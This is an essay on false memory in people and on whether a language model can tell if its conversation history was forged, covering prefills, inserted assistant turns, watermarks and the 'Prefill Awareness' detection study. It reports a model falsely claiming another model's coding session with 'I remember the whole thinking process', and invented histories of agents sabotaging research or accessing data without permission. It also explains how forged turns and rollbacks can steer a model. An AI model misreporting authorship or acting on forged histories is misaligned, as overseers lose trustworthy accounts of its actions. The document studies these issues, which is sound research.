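Nobody has copied a mind, but psychologists have found ordinary ways to make people seem to remember acts they did not perform. Goff and Roediger (1998), in *Imagination inflation for action events*, ran two experiments in which people heard descriptions of simple actions, such as breaking a toothpick. In some conditions they also performed the action or imagined performing it. In a second session, between ten minutes and two weeks later, they imagined performing actions one, three or five times. Some of these actions were new. Finally, they said which actions came from the first session, and whether they had performed, imagined or only heard each of them.

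In Goff and Roediger's experiment, the more often people imagined an action in the second session, the more often they later said they had performed it in the first when they had not. This happened even with actions that had not come up in the first session. Goff and Roediger explain the result by *source monitoring*, in which people judge where the contents of their minds came from. People rely on imperfect cues such as detail and familiarity, and repeated imagining can strengthen both.

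Ruth went over her errand several times in her head, so she is in much the same position. In the original calculation, her probability of having the apparent memory if she had not posted the letter was 0.05. If, for illustration, the rehearsals raise this to 0.2, the likelihood ratio falls from 18 to 4.5, and the probability that she posted the letter falls from about 0.95 to about 0.82.

People can falsely remember bizarre actions as well as ordinary ones. *Do you remember proposing marriage to the Pepsi machine?* describes an experiment in which people walked around a campus and either performed or imagined familiar and bizarre actions. Others watched the experimenter perform the actions or imagined her doing so. Two weeks later, people falsely remembered performances of both kinds of action after imagining them only once.

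Watching an action can have a similar effect. In the three experiments of *Observation Inflation*, some people falsely remembered performing actions that they had only watched. A possible explanation is that observing an action, like imagining one, involves simulating it, which leaves the observer with a representation of the movement similar to a performer's.

These observers come close to quasi-memory, because they seem to remember doing something that somebody else did. But they only watched the act, and now remember it from the agent's point of view. Nora's apparent memory is an accurate copy of Ruth's, whereas an observer's is a distorted memory of something she really saw.

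### Accepting a false record

In other experiments, researchers give people false information about what they did. Someone who receives a false record may *accept* it, meaning that she goes along with it, for instance by signing it. She may also *believe* that the act happened, or have an apparent memory of it. Evidence of acceptance is not by itself evidence of a false memory, because a person can sign a statement only to end an argument. Belief can also occur without apparent memory, as when someone believes her parents' story about a childhood visit that she doesn't seem to remember.

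In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found that people readily accept a false record of a choice. They showed participants pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants missed most of these swaps and explained choices they had not made, sometimes citing features that only the rejected face had. Johansson and Hall called this *choice blindness*.

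The experiment does not show that these people falsely remembered choosing the other face. A woman who says she chose a face for its earrings may be looking at the earrings in the photograph rather than recalling the moment of choosing. She accepts that she made the choice, and probably believes it, because she is holding the photograph and has no reason to suspect a trick.

In *Innocent but Proven Guilty* (2009), Robert Nash and Kimberley Wade tested whether people would accept a more damaging record. People took part in a computerised gambling task, and an experimenter later accused them of taking money they should have returned. Some saw a doctored video that appeared to show them taking it, and others were only told that such a video existed. Those who saw the video confessed with less resistance and were more likely to come to believe they had taken the money. Some people also supplied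 details of how it had happened. A signed confession shows only that a person accepted the accusation. Invented details suggest an apparent memory, though a person who trusts the video might also offer them as guesses.

### Lost in the mall

The best-known method of implanting a memory is to describe an invented event to someone and say that a relative reported it. In 1995 Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell gave 24 people descriptions of four childhood events and presented them all as coming from an older relative. Three of the events were real, but the fourth, in which the person got lost in a shopping mall, was invented. Six of the 24 reported at least a partial memory of the invented event.

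In *Lost in the mall again*, Murphy, Dawson and colleagues (2023) repeated the study in Ireland with 123 people. They excluded another 63 because relatives thought these people might really have got lost. The participants read the four stories and wrote down what they remembered, then discussed the stories in two video interviews, with a gap of one to two weeks before each. In one invented story, the participant, aged five, ran ahead in a supermarket to look at the sweets, could not find her mother, and cried until an elderly lady helped her.

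Researchers who had not conducted the interviews read the written answers and transcripts and judged whether each participant had a full memory, a partial memory or none. At the end, Murphy and colleagues also asked the participants whether they remembered each event.

| | Real events | Invented event |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers saw a full or partial memory in the written answers | 75% | 15% |
| The same, first interview | 82% | 19% |
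| The same, second interview | 87% | 35% |
| Participants said that they remembered the event | 75% | 14% |

A further 52 percent said they did not remember getting lost but believed it had happened. So two-thirds of the participants came to believe a false story about their childhood, most of them without claiming to remember it.

The gap between 35 and 14 percent partly reflects the difference between an apparent memory and a memory-belief. The researchers counted any element of remembering, however minor, as a partial memory, and 33 of the 43 people they counted had partial memories. Some of these participants may have pictured a shop and a kind old lady without taking the pictures to be memories. They would then resemble Martin and Deutscher's painter, except that he was wrong to think he had made up his scene.

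Even the people who said they remembered getting lost were not very sure of it. On a scale from 1 to 10, their willingness to testify in court that it had happened averaged 5.3, compared with 7.2 for real events. When the interviewer revealed that one of the four stories was false, 85 percent of all participants identified it, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. So the invented event usually seemed different, but many people used the difference only after they had a reason to look for it.

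Bernice Andrews and Chris Brewin (2024) argued from the same transcripts that the 35 percent figure is much too high. They broke the invented story into six core details and found that people with supposed false memories clearly recalled an average of only 1.47 (reported in Szojka, Block and La Rooy, 2025, *Is It Time to Leave the Shopping Mall Behind?*). According to Andrews and Brewin's abstract, reproduced in Tombs's *False Memories Are Harder to Create Than Once Thought*, 20 percent of those with full false memories and 58 percent of those with partial ones did not recall being lost. About half the people in both groups also described experiences that might have been real, such as getting lost in a different shop. After excluding doubtful cases step by step, Andrews and Brewin were left with a rate of 4 percent.

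*Still Lost in the Mall*, a 2025 reply by Wade and several others, rejects this figure. Since people build memories out of fragments, we should expect a false memory to contain pieces of real ones. If a woman once lost sight of her mother in a museum, her apparent memory of getting lost in a supermarket might include the panic from that day. Excluding her from the count would leave out a common way that false memories form.

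This seems right if the question is whether the supermarket event took place. Her apparent memory is a poor reason to think it did, wherever the panic came from. But Andrews and Brewin are also right that she differs from someone who has invented a whole episode, and her apparent memory may be good evidence that she once got lost somewhere. The 4 percent is best read as a rate for a narrower kind of false memory. None of the figures is very exact, because trained coders often disagreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, Murphy and colleagues' coders scored 0.60 for the main judgment, and Szojka and colleagues report that Andrews and Brewin's coders scored as low as 0.49.

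### False memories of committing a crime

In *Constructing Rich False Memories of Committing Crime*, Shaw and Porter (2015) tried to make people seem to remember doing something serious, rather than having something happen to them, such as getting lost as a child. They sent questionnaires to the parents or other carers of 126 students at a Canadian university, and interviewed 60 students whose carers knew of no such crime and no contact with the police. They told half of these students that between the ages of 11 and 14 they had committed a theft, an assault or an assault with a weapon, and that the police had become involved. They told the other half that they had experienced a different upsetting event, such as a dog attack.

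No student recalled the invented event at first. Over three interviews, about a week apart, the interviewer mixed true details into the false story, including the name of a friend from that time. She said that the student's carer had described the event and that most people can recover lost memories if they try hard enough. She also guided students through picturing the event and asked them to practise this at home every night. By the end, Shaw and Porter classed 21 of the 30 students in the criminal group as having false memories of crime. These students gave an average of about 72 details. On scales from 1 to 7, they rated their confidence in the memory at 2.9 and its vividness at 2.7. For a real event they had also discussed, the ratings were 5.3 and 4.7.

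A student had to meet six conditions to count as having a false memory. For example, she had to give at least ten details and repeat some of the false information. After the interviewer revealed the deception, she also had to say that she had believed that the event happened and that she had forgotten it. Because this last condition is about belief, a student who trusted her parents and speculated at length about what her crime must have been like could meet all six without seeming to remember committing it.

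Wade, Garry and Pezdek (2017), in *De-constructing Rich False Memories of Committing Crime*, gave the transcripts to two new judges, who classified them in three ways. With Shaw and Porter's method, the judges again found false memories in 70 percent of the criminal group. With two established methods that separate memories from beliefs, the results were quite different:

| Method | False memory | Belief or images only |
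|---|---|---|
| Lindsay and colleagues, 2004 | 30% | 43% |
| Scoboria and colleagues, 2017 | 26% | 43% |

Wade and colleagues also asked more than 300 members of the public to read some of the reports that Shaw and Porter had counted as false memories. The readers rated, from 0 to 100, their confidence that the student had an experience of remembering. In the first of two experiments, the average rating was about 66 for reports that the new judges also classed as memories, but only 17 for reports they classed as beliefs. The lower rates also fit earlier work better. In a combined analysis of 423 reports from similar studies, 22 percent of people had full or robust false memories.

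One can still defend the 70 percent as a rate of false belief. Shaw and Porter were interested in false confessions, and a suspect who believes she committed a crime may confess to it whether or not she seems to remember it. It is also unclear how well someone reading a transcript can tell what another person experienced. *Do False Memories Look Real?* (2020) describes two studies in which observers watched videos of the same person recalling a real event and an implanted one, and struggled to tell which was which. But as a rate of apparent memories of crime, somewhere between a quarter and a third is much better supported than 70 percent, and that is still a lot of people to have an apparent memory of a theft or an assault after three conversations.

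### What the rates show about ordinary memory

These percentages measure how often people develop an apparent memory of an event that did not happen, after someone has worked hard to produce one. They do not measure the share of people's memories that are false. To judge how much an apparent memory is worth as evidence, we also need to know how often people have one when the event did happen.

In Murphy and colleagues' study, participants said they remembered 75 percent of the real events and 14 percent of the invented ones. If a relative's story had an even chance of being real or invented, "I remember that" would have a likelihood ratio of roughly 5.4 and would raise the probability that the event happened to about 0.84. The researchers' judgments from the second interview, 87 and 35 percent, give a ratio of only about 2.5 and a probability of about 0.71. These figures may slightly overstate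 memory's reliability, because the relatives chose the real events and probably chose ones they thought a child would remember. Even so, an apparent memory was still some evidence that the event had happened, although the study was designed to mislead participants.

People form most of their apparent memories under less pressure than they would face in these experiments. Nobody tells Ruth every week that she posted a letter, or asks her to picture it each night. But pressure outside the laboratory can also be stronger than a university would permit in an experiment. Wade and others argue that laboratory rates may therefore be too low for some real cases. Szojka and colleagues argue that the rates are probably too high for allegations of child sexual abuse. Getting lost is easy to imagine, they argue, whereas children who have not been abused usually have no comparable idea of abuse, and those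 who have been abused are often reluctant to report it. Both arguments could be correct about different cases, since there is no reason to expect one rate of false memory to apply everywhere.

The experiments fit the view of most psychologists that people rebuild their experiences when they remember them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such memory *constructive* and adds that it is so even when it is working properly. As Michaelian argues, rebuilding can still be accurate most of the time. If Ruth's memory fills in the bakery on her way home because she always passes it, the added detail is almost certainly true. Katherine Puddifoot and Lisa Bortolotti go further and argue that the mechanisms behind certain false memories also make a person more likely to have other true beliefs.

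In Murphy and colleagues' study, the interviews that raised the share of false memories from 15 to 35 percent also raised the share of real events that people appeared to remember, from 75 to 87 percent. Someone who uses a relative's story to help her recall her childhood will usually do better than someone who ignores it, because relatives, unlike psychologists running these experiments, seldom make up events to test her memory.

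But some of that improvement may not have been remembering. At the start, participants showed no memory of 92 of the 368 real events, and by the second interview they appeared to remember 45 more real events than they had at first. For the invented event, 105 people showed no memory at the start, and the number who appeared to remember it later rose by 25, or about 24 percent of the 105. If suggestion worked equally well with the real stories, it could have produced about 22 of the 45 additional memories without any help from a trace of the event. These people would be right about what happened to them as children, but they would have learned it from the relative's story, like the man who learned about his own accident from a friend.

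## What a conversation history is for a language model

A chatbot receives the earlier part of a conversation as text, and whoever sends the text can change it. People who hear a false story about their childhood can compare it with whatever else they remember, but a chatbot usually has nothing to compare a false history with.

### How the past reaches the model

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. It uses billions of numbers called weights, which normally stay fixed after training. The model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words.

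Suppose Ruth asks a chatbot to draft a letter to her landlord, then asks for a shorter one. The application sends the model her first message again, labeled "user", followed by the draft, labeled "assistant", and her new message. Software joins these into one long text and marks where each turn begins. The model computes activations from this text and uses them to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the reply is complete. None of this changes the model's weights. When Ruth writes a third time, the model starts again from a longer text.

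Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, suggest thinking of each turn in a conversation as starting a new instance of the model. They add that any language model could receive another model's conversation history and act as if it had been in that conversation.

Developers routinely give a model assistant messages that it did not write. *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, describes the interface as "stateless" by default, so the developer sends the full history with each request. It adds that developers can write the earlier assistant messages themselves. *Conversation state*, the equivalent guide from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses a knock-knock joke as its example. The developer types the user's "knock knock", the assistant's "Who's there?" and the user's "Orange", and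 the model continues as though it had asked who was there.

Both companies can also store the history. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), the company launched a test version (beta) of message threads on 2 November 2026. A thread keeps the conversation on Anthropic's servers, so each later request contains only the new messages. It expires five minutes after the last request, and Anthropic deletes it within an hour of its last use. OpenAI saves responses for 30 days by default and lets developers link a request to the previous response. Developers can also keep a conversation with no such time limit.

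Storing a conversation makes requests smaller but doesn't change the kind of access the model has to its past. OpenAI still charges for all the earlier text in a linked chain as input, which suggests that the model still receives all of it for each reply. A developer could presumably also begin a stored conversation with turns the model never wrote.

A *prefill* is text that a developer writes as the beginning of a model's reply, for the model to continue. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 and earlier models accept prefills, while newer ones return an error. This restriction applies only when the final message is an assistant message, so developers can still write any of the earlier assistant messages.

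An assistant turn can also come from a different model even if no one has tampered with the history. Anthropic allows a conversation to switch from one Claude model to another partway through, and the second model then receives the first one's replies under the same label as its own.

### Why the text cannot reveal its author

Suppose that Ruth's landlord gets into her account and edits the chatbot's draft so that it offers an extra month's rent. Ruth then asks the chatbot why it made that offer. In a second conversation, the text is identical, but the chatbot wrote the offer itself. The model computes its activations only from its weights and the tokens, which are the same in both conversations, so the activations must also be the same, apart from small numerical differences. The model is therefore equally likely to apologise for the offer in either conversation.

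The identical-text argument is an inference from the architecture, not an experimental result. It implies that neither the model nor anyone who studies its activations can tell from identical text who wrote it. The case of Ruth and her double Nora, who have the same mind, is a thought experiment, but anyone who can copy a text can create the same situation with a language model.

The numerical differences arise because computers round numbers, and the rounding can vary with how the hardware divides up the work. They reveal little about who wrote a passage, because the model recomputes the activations for old passages when it processes a history again, and any differences in rounding then depend on the machines rather than the author. Providers often store activations to avoid repeating the calculation, but apart from rounding, the stored activations match what the model would compute again.

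The argument requires the whole text to be the same. Many recent models write hidden reasoning before they answer, and if that reasoning stays in the history, a forger has to supply it too. Some providers sign the reasoning to prevent forgery.

One of Comșa and Shanahan's experiments shows how a model can learn something about itself from its own text, and why it could be wrong. They asked Gemini Pro 1.0, a Google model, to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses tokens, was high or low. The model has no direct access to this setting. At a low temperature, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and correctly answered "LOW". At a high temperature, it wrote about hordes stampeding across flood plains "for love hidden in quivering scents" and correctly answered "HIGH". Comșa and Shanahan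 count this as a minimal kind of introspection, because the temperature affected the sentence and the sentence affected the answer. The model was sometimes wrong, and they did not measure how often.

But if someone had typed the sentence about quivering scents into a low-temperature reply, the model would have judged the same text and presumably answered "HIGH" again. Comșa and Shanahan asked for the sentence and the judgment in a single reply, partly so that one entity would produce both. This does not solve the problem for models that accept prefills, because someone else can also write the first part of a reply.

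A model can estimate how likely it would have been to write the passage. As it processes a text, it computes probabilities for the possible next tokens at each point, which it can compare with the actual words. If the model would almost never offer a landlord extra rent, such an offer in the passage is evidence that somebody else wrote it. Experiments are needed to show whether models can use this information when they answer questions.

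Researchers have asked language models about their earlier text in different ways. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) asks a model to consider whether its first sentence uses "phrasing you would naturally choose", which is a question about probability. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) asks in one of its prompts whether every word in the model's earlier turns was "actually written by you". If the identical-text argument is right, a model that has only the text can at best estimate the answer to this second question from how likely it was to write those words, even though the question sounds like one about memory.

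### The best possible accuracy

Statistics sets an exact limit on how good such estimates can be. Let P(x) be the probability that the model would write a passage x at this point in the conversation, and Q(x) the probability that the other author would write it. The *total variation distance* between the two is half the sum of the differences over all possible passages:

TV = ½ × Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

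It is 0 if the two authors write every passage with the same probability, and 1 if they never write the same passage. If the passage is equally likely to come from either author, the best possible accuracy is:

½ + ½ × TV

A judge who knows both sets of probabilities does best by guessing, for each passage, the author more likely to write it. The chance that passage x comes up and the judge is right about it is half the larger of P(x) and Q(x). The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the difference between them. Summed over all passages, the averages come to 1 and the half-differences come to TV. Halving the total gives the formula, (1 + TV)/2.

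Suppose Ruth asks the chatbot whether to send her letter by post or by email, and it would recommend post 98 percent of the time. The other author chooses between the two at random. The probabilities differ by 0.48 for each option, so the distance is 0.48 and the best possible accuracy is 74 percent. Given 100 answers from the model and 100 from the other author, a judge who guesses "supplied" only after seeing "email" is right about 98 of the model's answers and 50 of the other author's, or 148 out of 200. The judge misses the other 50 supplied answers because they recommend post, as the model probably would have.

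The limit depends on the other author's habits:

| The other author's answer | Total variation distance | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always "email" | 0.98 | 99% |
| "Post" or "email" at random | 0.48 | 74% |
| Always "post" | 0.02 | 51% |
| "Post" 98% of the time, like the model | 0 | 50% |

More text can raise the best possible accuracy. If the random author supplied ten separate answers of this kind, and the model would have chosen each one independently, accuracy would rise from 74 to nearly 99 percent. But against an author who matches the model's probabilities exactly, it stays at 50 percent however long the text is. A second copy of the same model, given the same history and settings, is such an author.

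Real accuracy will usually be lower than the limit, because the limit assumes that the judge knows how the other author writes. A model that suspects a forged turn seldom knows who forged it. Ruth's landlord might write in a style the model would never use, or he might ask another chatbot to imitate the model's style.

The formula also assumes that supplied text is as common as genuine text. That suits experiments such as *From Simulation to Enaction*, whose instructions give a 50 percent probability that researchers wrote the opening of the reply. In ordinary use, supplied turns may be much rarer. Suppose somebody else wrote only one answer in 100. In 10,000 conversations, the model would then recommend email 198 times itself, and the random author would recommend it 50 times. An answer of "email" would therefore still have about an 80 percent chance of being the model's own. The most accurate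 policy would be for the model to claim every answer, which would be right 99 percent of the time but would never detect a supplied answer.

So an improbable passage can be genuine. Someone who wants a history in which the model recommends email can ask for new replies until one does, which would take about 50 attempts on average, so he doesn't have to forge the history. *The Artificial Self* describes a related disadvantage for an AI whose conversation someone can roll back. If the AI resists a demand, the other party learns how it resists and can use that knowledge against an earlier version that has no memory of the exchange.

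### Watermarks

A watermark seems to get around the limit. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that when several next words would do equally well, the software chooses among them using a secret key and the last few words instead of an ordinary random number. Readers cannot see any difference, but someone with the key can check whether the words match the choices the key would have produced, and so estimate how likely it is that Claude helped write the text.

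This is compatible with the accuracy limit, because the key changes the probabilities. Without the key, "cold and grey" and "cold and overcast" might be equally likely, but someone with the key can work out which one the software would have picked. In a long passage, even an imitator who matches the model's ordinary probabilities perfectly would make different choices from the software using the key. But the text the model receives doesn't include the key, so a watermark helps whoever runs the detector but doesn't by itself help the model.

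The test also works badly on text that leaves little choice, such as most computer code, and on short passages, and "post" or "email" would be far too short. More importantly, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* notes that the watermark stays in text when people copy and paste it. If Claude wrote a paragraph for Ruth's landlord in another conversation and he pasted it into Ruth's, the watermark would correctly indicate that Claude wrote it, but not whether Claude wrote it to Ruth.

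### The case for calling it a memory

A conversation history does for a language model much of what memory does for a person, and it is the model's only access to the earlier turns. If Ruth loses her diary, she can still remember some of what was in it, but the chatbot cannot recall its first draft if the application leaves that draft out of the history.

*Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (Shanahan, 2025) shows how much a chatbot's use of the word "I" can depend on this link. Suppose a chatbot says it is happy to have helped, and later explains that it meant this earlier statement figuratively. If the user then objects that it claimed to feel real happiness in another window, the chatbot might reasonably deny having said so. Here "I" can only refer to something confined to one conversation. When a chatbot says "I am still learning", however, it seems to mean the underlying model,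 which many conversations share. Shanahan does not think there is one correct answer to what "I" refers to.

David Chalmers's *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* argues that people talk to virtual entities bound to "conversation-based memory threads", rather than to an abstract model or a piece of hardware. He calls these entities quasi-agents, with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. The forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* explains the idea with the shopping cart on a website. No single machine needs to hold the cart from one click to the next, but the customer still deals with one persisting cart. Similarly, different machines may compute successive replies, and the history passed between the machines makes those replies part of one thread.

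On this view, the history helps make the chatbot at the end of a conversation the same one Ruth spoke to at the beginning, which is close to the role Locke gave memory. According to the same post, the philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects this view. He identifies it with Derek Parfit's view of personal identity, on which psychological continuity is what matters in survival. The blog post *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) describes Chalmers's search for the interlocutor among models, hardware and threads as interesting but leading to a dead end.

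The history is outside the model, but this is also no objection, because a file on a server could play the same role as the metal boxes that Martin and Deutscher imagined.

### The case for calling it a document

*The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) argues the opposite, pointing out that a model retains nothing from one request to the next. The "memory" feature in many chatbots consists mostly of notes that the application stores elsewhere and puts back into the text. Text that no longer fits into the *context window*, the most text a model can process at once, drops out whether or not it is important.

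A conversation history is also like a document in that others can read it. If Ruth gives her conversation to a different chatbot, that chatbot has the same access to the draft as the one that wrote it. Human memory isn't like this, since Ruth's sister cannot consult Ruth's mental image of the postbox.

A conversation history is a document, so other people can write in it too. Shanahan observes that a self confined to one conversation is literally a transcript combined with a program. People can edit the transcript, copy it, merge it with another, or have a different model continue it. He thinks doing this to a person would be an affront to the integrity of the self.

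A model therefore has to rely on its history much as people rely on testimony, or what others tell them. Ruth's chatbot depends on the application to pass on its earlier words unchanged, just as the man who forgot a car accident depended on his friend's description of it. The assistant label is part of this testimony. Unlike Shoemaker's man who remembers shouting, a chatbot can have an accurate transcript and be wrong only about who wrote the assistant's side of it.

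### Applying the causal theory

Martin and Deutscher's theory suggests that the two descriptions can fit different parts of the same history. When the history contains the chatbot's own draft word for word, the chatbot's earlier activity has left a lasting trace that helps produce its reply, which is reasonably close to what the theory requires. The landlord's sentence about extra rent did not come from the chatbot's earlier activity, so the chatbot relies on it only as a document. If the application replaces an old exchange with somebody else's summary, the chatbot is more like the man whose friend retold the accident.

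Nothing in the text distinguishes these cases. The chatbot's draft may count as a memory because of how it got into the history, but the chatbot cannot tell how it got there by reading it. It is therefore safer to treat the whole history as a document when certifying what a model did, even if parts of it count as memories.

A model can treat its conversation history as a document and still trust it. Most of what people know about the past comes from documents and testimony, and in an ordinary chat application the assistant's side of the conversation is probably almost always genuine. If so, an assistant label can prima facie justify believing that the model wrote the turn. Evidence that the model is in an experiment where researchers supply half the turns would defeat that justification.

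One advantage of a genuine history over human memory is that it can contain what the agent produced. Ruth's mental image of the postbox only represents the posting, and may be wrong about the envelope or the street. If all the chatbot did was write a draft, its history contains the draft itself, so the history can't be wrong about the wording.

This advantage disappears when a model acts on the world outside the conversation. Anthropic's *Create a Message*, a technical reference for developers, gives the example of a model that writes a request for a stock price. The developer's software looks up the price and returns it in the next message. Sending an email could work the same way. If Ruth's chatbot wrote a request to send her letter and the history contains the reply "sent", the request may be the model's own, but the reply came from the software. The letter might still be in an outbox,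 much like the envelope in Ruth's coat.

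## Whether models notice that their history was altered

Researchers can alter a model's history and then ask the model about it to measure how well it judges whether it wrote an assistant turn. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Andy Wang, Parv Mahajan and four colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, did this with conversations ranging from a single question to a long coding session.

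### Questions with little at stake

Suppose someone inserts a turn into a chatbot's history in which it announces that it wants to take over the world, and the chatbot refuses to continue. It may have noticed that it did not write the turn, or it may only be objecting to the idea. Political opinions raise a similar problem, because a model may reason that a chatbot of its kind would never express one. Wang and colleagues therefore asked about harmless preferences, such as whether a wildflower garden is better than a manicured lawn.

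GPT-5, an OpenAI model, wrote 3,000 questions of this kind, and the researchers kept 1,527 after dealing with duplicates. GPT-5 then reworded each one in seven ways that required a choice. A question counted for a model only if the model chose the same option all seven times. Claude Opus 4.5 had 652 stable preferences by this test, and DeepSeek V3 had 346. Without this filter, a supplied answer might have been one the model could easily have given on its own. But the filter also gave each model a different set of questions, so their scores are not strictly comparable.

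The researchers then supplied text in one of three places:

- the model's reasoning, where the text leaned towards one option and broke off in mid-sentence for the model to continue
- the opening of its reply, where about 25 words committed it to an option
- an earlier turn, where it appeared to have given a complete answer before the user asked for a final one

The supplied text argued either for the option the model preferred or for the other one. After the model finished its reply, the researchers asked whether someone else had inserted any of its earlier content. The model had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first.

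The study tested eight models that accept prefills: Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, and the Chinese models Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3.

### What "me" and "not me" are worth

Opus 4.5 detected about 35 percent of insertions that argued against its preferences when they were in its reasoning or the opening of its reply, but only 9 percent when they were in an earlier turn. It never disowned text it had written itself.

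Detection rates are hard to interpret without false positive rates, and a model can score well on ordinary accuracy by always giving the same answer. Wang and colleagues therefore use *balanced accuracy*, the average of how often a model disowns supplied text and how often it claims its own. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50 percent. Opus 4.5's scores ranged from 55 percent for earlier turns to 68 percent for reasoning.

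The other models mostly did worse. Sonnet 4.5 also performed well above chance, with false positive rates of up to 4 percent. Gemini 3 Flash wrongly classified about 8 percent of its own reasoning as not its own. Qwen3-coder, DeepSeek V3 and the two older Google models detected almost no alterations.

In this experiment, a denial from Opus 4.5 was strong evidence of an insertion, but its claim to have written an earlier turn was almost no evidence that it had. To be cautious, suppose that its true false positive rate is 1 percent rather than zero. If it answers "not me" about the opening of a reply, the likelihood ratio in favour of an insertion is 0.35/0.01, or 35. When half of all openings are supplied, this raises the probability of an insertion from 0.5 to about 0.97. If it answers "me", the probability falls only to about 0.40, because it also answers "me" about most supplied openings.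 For an earlier turn, the probability rises to 0.90 after "not me" and falls to 0.48 after "me".

If somebody supplied only one opening in 100, however, the same "not me" would leave the probability of an insertion at about 0.26.

The wording of the question made a large difference. Opus 4.5 did better in every condition when the researchers let it reason before answering or explained how supplied text gets into a conversation. Under the strongest questioning, it detected 95 percent of insertions in its reasoning, and its balanced accuracy for earlier turns rose to around 70 percent. It did worse when they asked only whether it had written every word. Warning it at the start of the conversation also helped, but when the earlier turn was genuine, the warning raised the share of cases in which it abandoned its own position from 1 to 12 percent.

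The 95 percent figure is less impressive than it looks. The researchers could not write into the hidden reasoning of commercial models, so they placed reasoning with a visible "thinking" label in the reply. Opus 4.5 seldom produces this label in reply to a casual question. In 97 percent of the cases where it detected supplied reasoning, its explanation mentioned an odd structure, usually the label. It may have noticed only the odd structure and recognised nothing about the reasoning itself.

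For openings and earlier turns, Opus 4.5 most often said that the style did not sound like its own. It also pointed to contradictions between an earlier turn and its later answer, and to claims about experiences it does not have. For example, it disowned a preference for chewy gummies, saying it cannot taste anything. Yet one of its genuine answers favoured a ceramic mug partly for how it feels in the hands. If Opus 4.5 applied such explanations consistently, it would have to disown some of its own answers, so they may be partly afterthoughts.

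### Rejecting an answer without disowning it

Wang and colleagues also recorded whether a model's final answer moved away from the supplied position and back towards its own. One might expect this to happen when the model detects the insertion, but the two often came apart. For Opus 4.5, with text that argued against its preferences, the mismatches were as follows:

| Where the text was supplied | Detected it but went along with it | Returned to its own answer without detecting it |
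|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| Opening of the reply | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier turn | 4% | 28% |

To find out why, the researchers had other models reword the supplied text while keeping its argument. Rewording made the odds that Opus 4.5 would detect the text about 4.7 times as high, but had almost no effect on whether it returned to its own answer. When the text defended a position that went against the model's preference, the odds that the model would abandon that position were about 32 times as high as when the text agreed with its preference, but the odds of detection were only 1.7 times as high. So Opus 4.5 mostly used style to decide who had written a passage, and its usual preference to decide what to say next. For Gemini 3 Flash, however, the position affected detection and rewording did not.

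Returning to its usual answer does not show that a model has noticed the alteration. If Ruth always prefers post to email, she will go on choosing post after reading a note that recommends email, even if she thinks she wrote the note. After the researchers inserted an earlier turn in which Opus 4.5 favoured manicured lawns, it chose the wildflower garden and explained, "My first answer leaned toward what's conventionally valued," although it had never given that answer. People in Johansson and Hall's experiment also treated a false choice as their own, but instead of taking it back, they gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected.

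More objectionable text did not lead to more detection. In another test, with 331 questions about ethics and about an AI's own aims, Opus 4.5 rejected 87 percent of the positions in supplied reasoning, compared with 49 percent for harmless preferences. But its balanced accuracy at detecting the supplied text fell from 67 to 53 percent, close to chance. In one case, the supplied turn argued that it is wrong to wake a niece for school. Opus 4.5 corrected this but treated it as its own mistake, writing that its first response had been "overthinking it to an absurd degree."

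Open models, which anyone can download and run, also make this error. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim, 2026) found that ten of them claimed, on average, to have intended 25.3 percent of the replies whose openings the researchers had written for them.

### Misconduct, success and hidden tags

Longer histories give a model more evidence, but also more misleading clues. Wang and colleagues gave models 500 invented histories in which an AI agent does something seriously wrong, such as sabotaging research or accessing data without permission. They had each model continue the history, then asked whether it had written the earlier messages. Opus 4.5 answered no 88 percent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also answered no in many cases.

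The test had no control for false positives, so the apparent improvement from 9 to 88 percent may not mean that Opus 4.5 can tell when its history was altered. A control would have needed histories in which the models really had misbehaved, and these are hard to obtain. People are often reluctant to admit wrongdoing, and the experiment does not rule out that Opus 4.5 would also disown 88 percent of its own misconduct. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, and its denials would be no evidence that its history was altered.

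The researchers did have controls for three kinds of innocent history: coding sessions, other tasks that used tools, and ordinary chats. Six models each produced their own histories and then judged both these and the others' work, making 17,835 transcripts in total. Balanced accuracy varied with the kind of history and with the wording of the question, as the results for two of the models show:

| What the question did | Opus 4.5, coding | Opus 4.5, chats | GPT-5.2, coding | GPT-5.2, chats |
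|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned that the messages might be inserted | 80% | 52% | 41% | 74% |
| Asked only whether the model wrote every word | 54% | 55% | 42% | 54% |
| Mentioned insertion and asked for careful thought | 52% | 51% | 55% | 66% |
| Explained insertion and listed signs of it | 77% | 52% | 58% | 73% |

It seems more likely that each kind of history offers different clues, and that each question directs the model to some of them, than that the model has a general ability to recognise its own work. A model with that ability should not do well on coding and fail on chats, or lose the ability when someone asks it to think carefully.

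Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 used success as a clue to authorship and were more likely to claim a coding session as their own if it had solved the problem. In an example the researchers selected, Gemini 2.5 Pro read a session that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed successfully, claimed the work, and added, "I remember the whole thinking process." Its answer takes the form of a memory-belief, but it had only another model's transcript and no such process to remember.

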